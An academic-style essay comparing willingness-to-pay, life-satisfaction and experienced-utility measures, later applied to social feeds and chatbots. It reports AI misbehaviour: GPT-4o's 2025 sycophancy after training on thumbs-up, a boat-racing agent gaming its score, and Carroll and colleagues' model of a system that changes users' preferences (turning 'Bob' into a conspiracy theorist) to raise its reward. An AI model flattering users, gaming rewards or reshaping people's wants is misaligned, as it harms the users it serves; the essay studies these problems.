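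*Using Happiness Surveys to Value Intangibles* (van Praag and Baarsma, 2005) combines the two kinds of evidence in a study of aircraft noise and people living around Amsterdam Airport. Economists usually assume that house prices fully reflect the harm from noise. In a perfect housing market, homes under a flight path would be cheap enough to compensate for the noise, leaving residents no worse off than people elsewhere.

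If moving is difficult or expensive, the discount on noisy homes may be too small. Van Praag and Baarsma therefore add a residual cost, which they estimate from residents' life satisfaction. Suppose the discount is worth £300 a year, and residents would need another £200 a year to be as satisfied as similar people in quiet places. The noise then costs them £500 a year, but an official who relied on house prices alone, the evidence Sugden prefers for such cases, would count only £300.

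Van Praag and Baarsma use a survey to measure only the harm from noise that house prices don't already reflect, which avoids double counting. The compensation they derive depends on the noise level, the resident's income, how far prices already reflect the noise and whether the home has insulation, so two neighbours under the same flight path could be due different amounts.

### Illness as people imagine it and as patients live it

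To calculate QALYs, British health officials describe a patient's state in terms of mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. They then look up that state's value on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. These values come from the preferences of members of the public, most of whom have to imagine the illness.

The economist Paul Dolan developed the values that Britain relied on for decades and published them in 1997. In *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health* (2008), Dolan and Kahneman argued against valuing health by preferences of this kind. They thought decision utility was unlikely to give meaningful information about what different experiences are like, and wanted economists to develop measures of experienced utility. The evidence that healthy people underestimate how much patients adapt supports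 their argument.

Becaris Publishing reports that a new set of values has replaced Dolan's. The new set distinguishes five levels of severity instead of three, and gives relatively more weight to anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities. Using measured experience would probably shift priorities further towards mental illness, because people don't seem to get used to it.

Measuring experience would be much less welcome to the colostomy patients who would give up 18 of their next 120 months to have normal bowels. By that trade-off, the condition deprives them of 1.5 QALYs over the ten years, worth about £105,000 at the Treasury's 2019 price. But their moods were similar to other people's, so an official who measured only mood would value a cure at close to nothing.

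Dolan and Kahneman's argument is strong against the guesses of healthy people but weaker here, because these patients know what a colostomy is like. Health officials could still use preferences but ask patients instead of the public, which would remove much of the error without ignoring what patients want.

### Adding up different people's answers

Adding up WELLBYs makes sense only if points on the life satisfaction scale are comparable. The Treasury notes that studies typically assume that going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change means the same for everybody.

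Without the assumption of equal steps, even a comparison of averages can be arbitrary. For example, if the two residents of one town rate their lives at 4 and 9, and the two residents of another both answer 6, the first town has the higher average, 6.5 against 6. But if each step above 6 is really worth only a third of a step below it, the 9 becomes a 7 and the first town's average falls to 5.5. The conversion keeps every answer in the same order, so if the answers show only who is more satisfied than whom, we can't use the survey to decide which average is right.

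Some rankings depend less on how answers are converted into levels of satisfaction. If the residents of one town answer 6 and 9 and those of another answer 4 and 8, the first town ranks higher under every conversion that keeps the answers in order. Rounding leaves a little doubt, because two people who both answer 6 may not be equally satisfied.

A possible conversion may still be implausible, because people who answer on a scale from 0 to 10 may well try to space the numbers evenly. On the estate, the façade would rank above the quieter road only if each point it added were worth more than two and a half times as much as each point the road added. The council can ask whether there is any reason to believe that, which is more useful than rejecting all averages.

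Differences in how people use the scale are harder to deal with. If someone always answers two points too high, the error cancels out in a before-and-after comparison. But if someone squeezes all their answers into the middle of the scale, a large improvement in their life looks small. Such habits matter less in comparisons between large, similar groups, but they could mislead an official if, say, young people used more of the scale than old people and a policy mainly helped the young.

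Researchers can try to correct for this by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary lives. Suppose Priya gives a lonely man with a bad knee a 5 and a healthy man with close friends a 9, while Tom gives them 4 and 6. Her ratings are four points apart and his are two, so a researcher might count each of his points as two of hers. But if Tom uses the scale as Priya does and cares less about health and friends, the correction would exaggerate every change in his life. The patients' ratings of dandruff and an unpleasant boss served as a similar check.

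Adding up money also involves comparisons between people. A poor resident may offer £400 for the same quiet that a rich one would pay £1,000 for. HM Treasury lets officials adjust for this by multiplying a group's gains by a weight of (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3. For a group with half the national median income, the weight is about 2.46, so the £400 counts as about £985. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. Using it to compare residents assumes that money matters to them in much the same way.

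### Are satisfied people getting what they want?

When someone rates their life at 7, they may be reporting how it feels, but they may also be judging how far they have got what they want, including things outside their own mind, such as their children's success. If so, an official could use well-being surveys to measure preference satisfaction without asking people how much they would pay for things.

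Adler sets out this interpretation to argue against it. People want different things and use the scale differently, and they may change how they use it over time. Someone who lowers their standards after an injury might give the same 7 as before, but would pay a great deal to undo the injury. Adler concludes that life satisfaction is poor evidence of how far people's preferences are satisfied, and that surveys asking directly about preferences are much better.

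Adler is also cautious about treating the surveys as evidence of experience, considers the hedonist view of well-being highly controversial, and finds it more plausible that experience is one part of well-being. On that view, a WELLBY total can inform an official's decision but cannot justify it alone. Asking people directly about their preferences has its own problem, because their answers show the same anomalies that made economists look for an alternative.

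### What happened to measured experience

Frijters (2024), in *Happiness fast and slow?*, knows of no official well-being evaluation that includes a clear measure of how people feel from moment to moment. The Treasury accepts that momentary measures may suit brief pleasures, such as a trip to the cinema, but it has no standard monetary value for them. In official British surveys, people rate how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, but each rating summarises the whole day from memory.

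The choice of measure can determine whether a policy looks worthwhile. The Treasury cites an estimate that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points on top of the effect of lost income. It values that 0.46-point loss at £5,980 a year. But Frijters reports that in studies using the day reconstruction method, unemployed people were as happy over the day as people with jobs. They felt worse during each activity but spent less time working, which was an unpleasant activity.

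Some invented ratings show how this can happen. An employed person spends eight hours at work, rated 2.5 an hour, and eight hours on other things, rated 4 an hour, for a total of 52. An unemployed person spends all 16 hours at 3.25 an hour, also for a total of 52. Judged by total utility, a scheme that found the unemployed person a job would bring no benefit apart from the wages and what they produced.

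Frijters sees this as evidence against momentary measures, because unemployed people are desperate to find work and suffer a lot of mental stress. Their stress is a good reason to suspect that the day reconstructions miss something people feel. Their desire for work is less decisive evidence, because people's choices can fail to reflect their experience.

By 2018, however, Kahneman had changed his mind about what people want. "People don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term," he told the newspaper *Haaretz*. He thought they cared much more about being satisfied with the story they tell about their lives. Official practice is therefore closer to his later view than to his 1997 proposal. Governments have accepted that it can be better to ask people about their lives after a change than beforehand what they would pay for it. They have not adopted the hour-by-hour record of experience,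 equal weight for every moment or the sum over time.

Officials who adopted measures of daily feeling would need new monetary values as well as new surveys. Among the Texas women, income was much more weakly related to daily feeling than to life satisfaction. If a rise in income added only a quarter as much to daily feeling as to life satisfaction, the Treasury's high estimate of £15,649 per point would become about £62,600. Policies that improve people's days would then look far more valuable compared with policies that raise their incomes.

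Frijters also sees a danger in judging policy by people's stories. A government judged this way can improve its results by persuading people to see their lives more favourably, even if nothing else changes. The loss of accurate information would matter under this standard only if it led people to make choices that noticeably worsened their stories.

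## What clicks, ratings and mood surveys tell an automated system

An official who has both a willingness-to-pay survey and a well-being survey can compare them and decide how far to trust each. The designers of a program that picks posts for a social media feed have to decide in advance what to measure, because the program gives every candidate post a score and shows the ones that score highest. What the score is meant to measure is the system's objective, and it has to be something the designers can observe.

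| Signal | What it records | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, replies, time spent | What people do | Decision utility |
| Ratings, answers to "do you want more like this?" | What people say they want or approve of | Preference, as they judge it themselves |
| Reported mood | How people feel | Experienced utility |
| Reported life satisfaction | How people rate their life overall | Life satisfaction |

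Behaviour is the easiest signal to collect, because people produce it whenever they use the product. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues report that in April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply, repost or stay for at least two minutes.

The table has no row for Sugden's opportunity criterion, because that criterion depends on what a product leaves people free to obtain, not on how they respond to it. Twitter's users could switch to a feed that listed the newest posts first. Under the criterion, that option counts in Twitter's favour even if hardly anyone used it.

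### A reader who wants five posts and reads ten

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a company could harm its users by maximising engagement even if it cared only about their welfare. They compare the company to a host watching a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A host who judges only by how much the guest eats will refill the bowl in both cases.

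In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has a reflective side and an impulsive side, and sees items such as posts or videos one at a time. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and it stays interested after each one with probability q. Viewing an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. With probability p, which they call the content's *moreishness*, an item grips the impulsive side and the user goes straight on to the next one without stopping to decide.

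The reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the user stays until an item fails to grip the impulsive side. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, which bring no benefit and cost W each. The expected number of items, T, and their expected value to the reflective side, S, are therefore:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if S would be negative. The table shows five possible feeds when v is 2 and W is 1.

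| Feed | q | p | Items consumed | Considered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The company sees the number of items in a session but not their value to the user. Two of the feeds produce sessions of ten items, but one is worth 10 to the user and the other is worth nothing. If the company keeps making the original feed more moreish, engagement rises from 5 to 8 to 10, then drops to zero because the user deletes the app. The company could not have predicted that drop from session lengths.

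Moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose gripping posts are also better posts, so that raising p from 0 to 0.5 raises v from 2 to 2.4. The user now consumes six items instead of five, and their considered value rises from 5 to 6. But if the company raises p further, to 0.75, and v rises to 2.6, the user consumes eight items and their considered value falls back to 5.

Engagement can also be misleading when impulse plays no part. A company might replace one good instructional video with a long series that makes the same point more slowly. If q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while v falls from 2 to 1.2, the user watches ten items instead of five, and the user's considered value falls from 5 to 2.

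Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising considered value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A company can't observe either condition directly, so they suggest checking with surveys. The company could ask people how satisfied they were with the session they had just finished, and see whether satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer. It could also ask how long they had meant to stay. Users of the very moreish feed would say they wanted five items, and the company would know they consumed ten.

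This unwanted time is a useful warning but a poor objective. It is zero for people who never open the app, and it can rise when a feed improves, as it does for the feed with p at 0.5 and v at 2.4, which is better than the original but adds one unwanted item.

The model treats the reflective side's preferences, a kind of corrected preference, as the person's actual ones. It thereby assumes an answer to a question on which Kahneman and Sugden disagreed. Sugden, who would value a drinker's drinks by what he will pay for them in the evening, would ask why the person who planned to read five posts should overrule the one who is enjoying the tenth. S does not measure experienced utility either, because someone may value an hour of distressing news on reflection because they think they ought to know about it.

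### Three verdicts on the same tweets

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

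The table shows how the engagement-ranked posts compared with the newest posts, in standard deviations. All these differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see posts like it, all posts | +0.06 |
| User wants to see posts like it, political posts only | −0.18 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels anxious | +0.12 |
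| Reader feels sad | +0.09 |

Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so it was a clear success by that measure. But it was barely better than listing the newest posts at showing users what they said they wanted, and it was worse for political posts.

Whether the ranking made people feel better or worse overall depends on the weights someone chooses for each feeling, as with the questionnaire for the Texas women. Happiness rose by 0.12, while the three unpleasant feelings rose by an average of 0.16. If happiness gets the same weight as all three unpleasant feelings together, the ranking made people feel slightly worse, but a somewhat higher weight for happiness would reverse this conclusion.

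Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten or so posts that person most wanted to see. Its posts expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in the engagement feed, but mostly because it left out posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so people evidently wanted to avoid attacks on their own side more than attacks in general.

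Many posts tied because people could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts. This greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing people more posts from their own. But the preference for civility came from the researchers, so the feed no longer followed users' wishes alone.

The third feed drew on only about twenty posts per person, half of which the engagement ranking had selected. With millions of posts to choose from, Twitter might have found civil posts from the other side that people were glad to read. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole.

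### Twenty-five dollars a week to leave Facebook

Asking people about single posts can't show whether they would feel better without the platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, tested whether users felt better after deactivating their accounts before the 2020 US presidential election. The study was a joint project with Meta, which owns both platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to deactivate their account for $25 a week.

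The researchers randomly offered 27% of participants $150 to stay away for six weeks and offered everyone else $25 to stay away for only the first week. Both groups deactivated, so the comparison measured the effect of about five extra weeks away. At the end, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

An index of the three feelings improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for people who left Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. Averaged over the two platforms and three feelings, the improvement is equivalent to only about 4% of people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

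The payments suggest that the platforms benefited their users, while the mood reports suggest mild harm. An analyst who valued Facebook by willingness to accept might put a participant's loss from giving it up at as much as $25 a week, though some participants might have left for less, or for nothing. The study also excluded everyone who wanted more than $25, so it provides little evidence about the people most attached to their accounts.

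People may have demanded payment because they wrongly expected to feel worse without Facebook. Or they may have expected to feel no worse but wanted to keep up with a local group or see pictures of their grandchildren. To find out which, researchers would have to ask people to predict their mood before they left Facebook, as Benjamin and colleagues did with happiness. A change in mood also has no agreed price, so nobody can show that the improvement was worth more or less than $25.

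Phone records from some of the participants in the experiment showed that people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but only 9 fewer on their phone's apps in total. People who left Instagram used their phones about as much as before. The small gains in mood therefore come mainly from replacing one app with others, rather than from going offline. A longer absence, or one in which friends left too, might have had a different effect.

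### When everyone would rather leave together

The last possibility matters, since people may use a platform mainly because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They used real payments to measure how much students would need to be paid to leave a platform by themselves, and how much they would pay to have other students leave as well.

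In early figures from 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues found that users would need to be paid $59 on average to quit TikTok while others stayed on it, and $47 to quit Instagram. But they would pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

| What happens to TikTok | Value to an average user, compared with everyone staying |
|---|---|
| Everyone leaves | +$28 |
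| Everyone stays | $0 |
| The user leaves alone | −$59 |

The average user would choose to keep the app every day while wishing that it did not exist. An analyst who compares only the bottom two rows would miss that wish and conclude that TikTok is worth $59 to this person. A recommender system that counts clicks misses it too, because a click shows what someone wants while everyone else is still on the app. The Facebook experiment has the same limitation, because the people who left had friends who stayed.

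Not every student felt this way. In a 2024 version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. People without an account would pay $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram, according to *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a research summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

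This is a problem for preference satisfaction only if the analyst looks at one person's choices at a time, because the students had a clear preference and the experiment measured it. It is a harder problem for Sugden, because students who are free to leave TikTok still can't buy a campus without it. His model of exchange assumes that people care only about what they themselves own, so its guarantee that a competitive market serves everyone doesn't extend to this case. But his method of cost-benefit analysis does count effects on people outside a voluntary transaction, such as the effect of the faster trains on drivers, and an analyst could arguably treat other people's TikTok accounts in the same way.

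### Training an assistant on thumbs-up

A chatbot composes its responses, so its designers must find a way to score new text. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explains how it did this for ChatGPT. It took a model trained on a large amount of text and trained it further on examples of ideal responses. Then it used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them with reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals covered whether responses were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed OpenAI's published rules of behaviour, and whether users liked them.

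On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o. For this update, it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses to the signals used in training. The updated model was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

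A thumbs-up records a judgement made just after reading an answer, and people often approve of being told they are right. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new thumbs-up signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An invented example shows how changing the weight given to each signal can do this.

| Response to a weak business plan | Main signal | User approval | Score if approval counts for 20% | Score if approval counts for 50% |
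|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Praises the plan | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

Once approval counts for more than a third of the score, training favours the praise, even though neither response has changed. The user may well be grateful for the praise until the business fails.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI put the users' response above the testers' concerns and later called this "the wrong call".

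Respecting what users want did not require that decision. People who press thumbs-up on a kind answer have not said they want an assistant that is kind whatever the facts. OpenAI could have asked them directly or let them choose. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models, and to block a release over such problems even when users' ratings were good.

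Those commitments date from spring 2025. That December, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) still described typical training as optimising for preferences that users express in single interactions. The researchers also scored 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 on how far each one tried to form a relationship with the user. The average score rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

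### What a month of conversation does

Kirk and colleagues studied how single ratings compare with longer-term effects. They made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by directly adjusting its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, said they had emotions and talked about themselves, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

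| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, average over the month | No clear difference |
| Mood after a conversation, average over the month | 2.5 points better |
| Emotional health after the month | No difference |
| Loneliness and social connection after the month | No clear difference |

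A developer who trained on ratings from the first conversation would choose a warm model by a wide margin. That margin would be 62% smaller with ratings from the twentieth conversation, and ratings of helpfulness alone would give no reason to prefer either model. Warm models also made people more eager to seek companionship from AI in future, so they changed one of the preferences a developer might use to judge them.

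The result for mood shows why Kahneman wanted to add up feelings over time. If a conversation lifts a person's mood by 2.5 points for the half hour afterwards, it raises their average over 16 waking hours by less than 0.1 points. A survey at the end of each chat would record a success, although a reconstruction of the whole day would show almost no change.

People can approve of an AI that harms their social well-being. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people. In one that lasted three weeks, those who talked to a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Yet when participants could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

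It is harder to say whether chatbots make people lonelier, because lonely people may use them more. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show that the chatbot was responsible. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being.

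Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by randomising who had to stop. Their 625 participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

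Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks. They also saw more people in person, and some said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Those who stopped did not report working longer hours. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely than the other group.

Their mood did not clearly change, but the study could have missed an effect as large as Facebook's. The researchers chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, five times the improvement among people who left Facebook. The loneliness result also needs some caution, because everyone knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers got similar estimates when they adjusted for the dropouts.

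As with Facebook, people wanted to be paid to give up something even though going without it left them slightly better off in one respect. But there is less reason here to think they were mistaken. An assistant that drafts a report in a minute is useful whether or not it affects how its user feels, and a person can sensibly accept a little more loneliness in exchange. They can do so knowingly only if they realise that using the assistant makes them lonelier, which is not obvious to someone using AI to fix a spreadsheet.

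Chatbots can also help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI system designed to support well-being, found that positive feelings increased, and loneliness fell faster over a semester among people who had the system than among people who did not. Whether people want such help may also matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) bases the finding in its title on a 28-day trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT. If that finding is right, trials that assign everyone to chat may understate the benefit to people who would have chosen to, and a developer who tracked only average mood could miss that benefit.

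Zhao and colleagues want developers to judge assistants partly by how they affect people's opportunities to connect with one another. An assistant trained towards that goal might sometimes suggest asking a colleague, even when it could answer faster itself. Some users would be grateful for these suggestions, but others would need a way to turn them off.

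## When a system changes the wants and feelings it is scored on

A warm chatbot can make people want more companionship from AI, and a government can persuade people to see their lives more favourably. An official usually compares a few policies and measures their effects occasionally, whereas an AI system can try millions of messages, adapt them to each person and repeat whatever raises its score. If the easiest way to raise the score is to change what people want or feel, training may well produce a system that does so, even though nobody intended it.

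Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, expects the link between satisfying preferences and making people better off to weaken when systems shape the wants they satisfy. A purchase is some evidence that the buyer has gained when the want arose independently of the seller, but much weaker evidence when the seller is a system that satisfies "wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow".

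### Four things an assistant could do

Suppose Nadia uses an AI assistant in the evenings and hopes to learn Spanish. The table gives invented scores for four things the assistant could do. Before it does anything, her mood is 5 out of 10, half of her wants are met and she has ten activities open to her.

| Action | Reported mood | Wants met | Activities open to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help: teach her Spanish | 6 | 60% | 14 |
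| Flatter: tell her that her Spanish is already superb | 9 | 50% | 10 |
| Induce an easily met want: get her hooked on a quiz game | 7 | 90% | 10 |
| Narrow her options: cancel her other bookings | 5 | 55% | 4 |

An assistant that maximised her mood would flatter her, and one that maximised the share of her wants that are met would get her hooked on the quiz. Teaching her Spanish scores best only if the assistant is judged by the number of activities open to her, because Spanish lets her do things she couldn't do before.

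At first, none of the three scores favours cancelling Nadia's bookings. But if she gradually stopped wanting the activities she had lost, the share of her wants that are met could rise to 95%, and cancelling would then score higher than the quiz.

Some evidence suggests that people approve of influence they might later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with the AI model Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases were rare, but among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-ups than average. The researchers note that these ratings might also reflect a real desire to let someone else decide.

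The quiz does well only if we count the wants Nadia has after the assistant has changed them, because it does nothing to satisfy her original wants. So a designer who chooses preference satisfaction as the objective still has to decide which of her preferences the system should satisfy.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state of the world. The system's goal is to maximize its total reward. The usual version has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores how good each action is.

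Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which includes anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, so the system can change which reward function the person judges it by.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He becomes a conspiracy theorist if it shows them and returns to his natural state if it stops. Natural Bob gives a day without conspiracy theories a score of 10 and a day with them −100. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives a day with them 100 and a day without them −100. These are the totals for three days, starting with natural Bob.

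| Who judges | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob judges every day | 30 | −300 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob judges every day | −300 | 300 |
| Bob judges each day as he is that day | 30 | 100 |
| Bob judges all three days as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

The third row resembles Kahneman's total utility because it adds up Bob's judgements of each moment, made at the time, although he may be judging more than how he feels. Influencing him for H days scores −100 + 100(H − 1), because he objects only on the first day. Doing nothing scores 10H. Influence therefore scores higher if the system plans over three or more days.

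Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of cases with two cognitive states, where the system cannot undo its influence. If a person's average reward can be higher after a change of state than it could ever be without one, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. The person's initial objection doesn't matter in the long run, because it lowers the total reward only once.

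The daily total is hard to defend by scoring natural Bob's first day much lower than −100 on the grounds that he really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. If natural Bob can lower his score to protect himself, the conspiracy theorist can raise his own in response, and there is no obvious point at which they would stop.

### Eight definitions of alignment

*Alignment* means making an AI system act as people want it to. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of it for people whose preferences change, and work out what each would recommend in several examples. In one, adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but never gets round to it. An assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate the life once he had it.

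| Definition | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Leave alone | Influence |
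| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | Leave alone | Leave alone |

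The researchers think recommender systems that maximise engagement over time come closest to using real-time reward, since each click shows what the user thinks at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is closer to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. A system that needs only their approval afterwards can get it by flattering them or hiding information. With Derek, the final-reward system goes further by pushing him into poetry and letting him stop just before the end, so that he looks back on it while he loves the idea of being a poet.

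Relying on the person's initial judgement can still leave the system a reason to influence them. It does in Derek's case, because he initially wants a life that will change him. It can also hold people to preferences they no longer have. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, and later lost interest, the system would try to convert him back.

Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably help either. In another example, clickbait attracts a user today but destroys their trust in the recommendations tomorrow. A system that plans one step ahead shows the clickbait. Planning further ahead harms Bob, but it protects this user because the system avoids the clickbait.

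Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both Bob and Derek alone whatever the designer chooses. ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable) requires the system's behaviour to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person it could bring about. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the system picks one for which any alternative that is better for one version is worse for another. In many cases the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing. A system that never influenced anyone would be safe in this respect but would make a poor tutor or therapist.

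ParetoUD can also allow a system to influence people in odd ways. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, which gives him a score of −1. A system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. Since he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, he ends up drinking two. Calm Charlie would score this at 0, an improvement. Anxious Charlie scores it at −5, but he would score one unit even lower, so he also prefers two. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to frighten Charlie, even though his actual score falls from −1 to −5. The anxiety doesn't count against the plan because anxious Charlie would be anxious however much he drank.

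### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give Diana exactly the same numbers as Bob, so any rule that uses only those numbers will nudge Diana if and only if it converts Bob.

Many people would want the system to help Diana and leave Bob alone. The researchers are less sure about Diana, since she may have every right not to be bothered. To justify treating the two cases differently, a designer needs to know something other than how strongly each version of the person likes the result, such as whether the new view rests on true beliefs or whether the person agreed to the influence.

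Better measurement would not solve this, because the model already gives the system perfect information about every reward function. Finding one true reward function underneath the changing ones would require either removing every bias from a person's answers or asking the person under ideal conditions that nobody can create. Economists who look for corrected preferences have the same difficulty, but it is worse here because the system can influence the evidence.

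Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose wishes count. They also acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express a preference about being influenced. This is a serious omission, because the model can represent Natural Bob's dislike of conspiracy theories but not his view on whether a machine should be allowed to change his mind.

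### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

Carroll and colleagues do not specify what a reward function measures. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six things a designer might want an AI system to follow.

A system that follows a person's *instructions* might take them too literally. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got it. When researchers trained a system to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following the person's *expressed intentions*, meaning what they intend the system to do, would be better. But people can intend something harmful, or intend something sensible on the basis of a mistake.

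*Revealed preferences* are the ones a system infers from behaviour. Many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and everyday behaviour is weak evidence of what people would want in a rare emergency. Gabriel also points out that people want things that harm them, want to control how others live, and learn to want less when they have few opportunities. *Informed preferences*, those a person would have if they were rational and informed, avoid some of these errors. But a rational, informed person can still want to hurt somebody.

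A system could instead serve a person's *interests*, meaning what is objectively good for them. Most accounts include health, security, education and relationships. Experienced utility would make up all of a person's interests only if hedonism were true. But serving one person's interests isn't always right, since stealing might be in their interest.

Gabriel therefore favours aligning a system with *values*, so that it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. This target can combine the others. For instance, a system might follow its user's directions unless they would harm someone else. People disagree about values, so Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles for AI, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it in.

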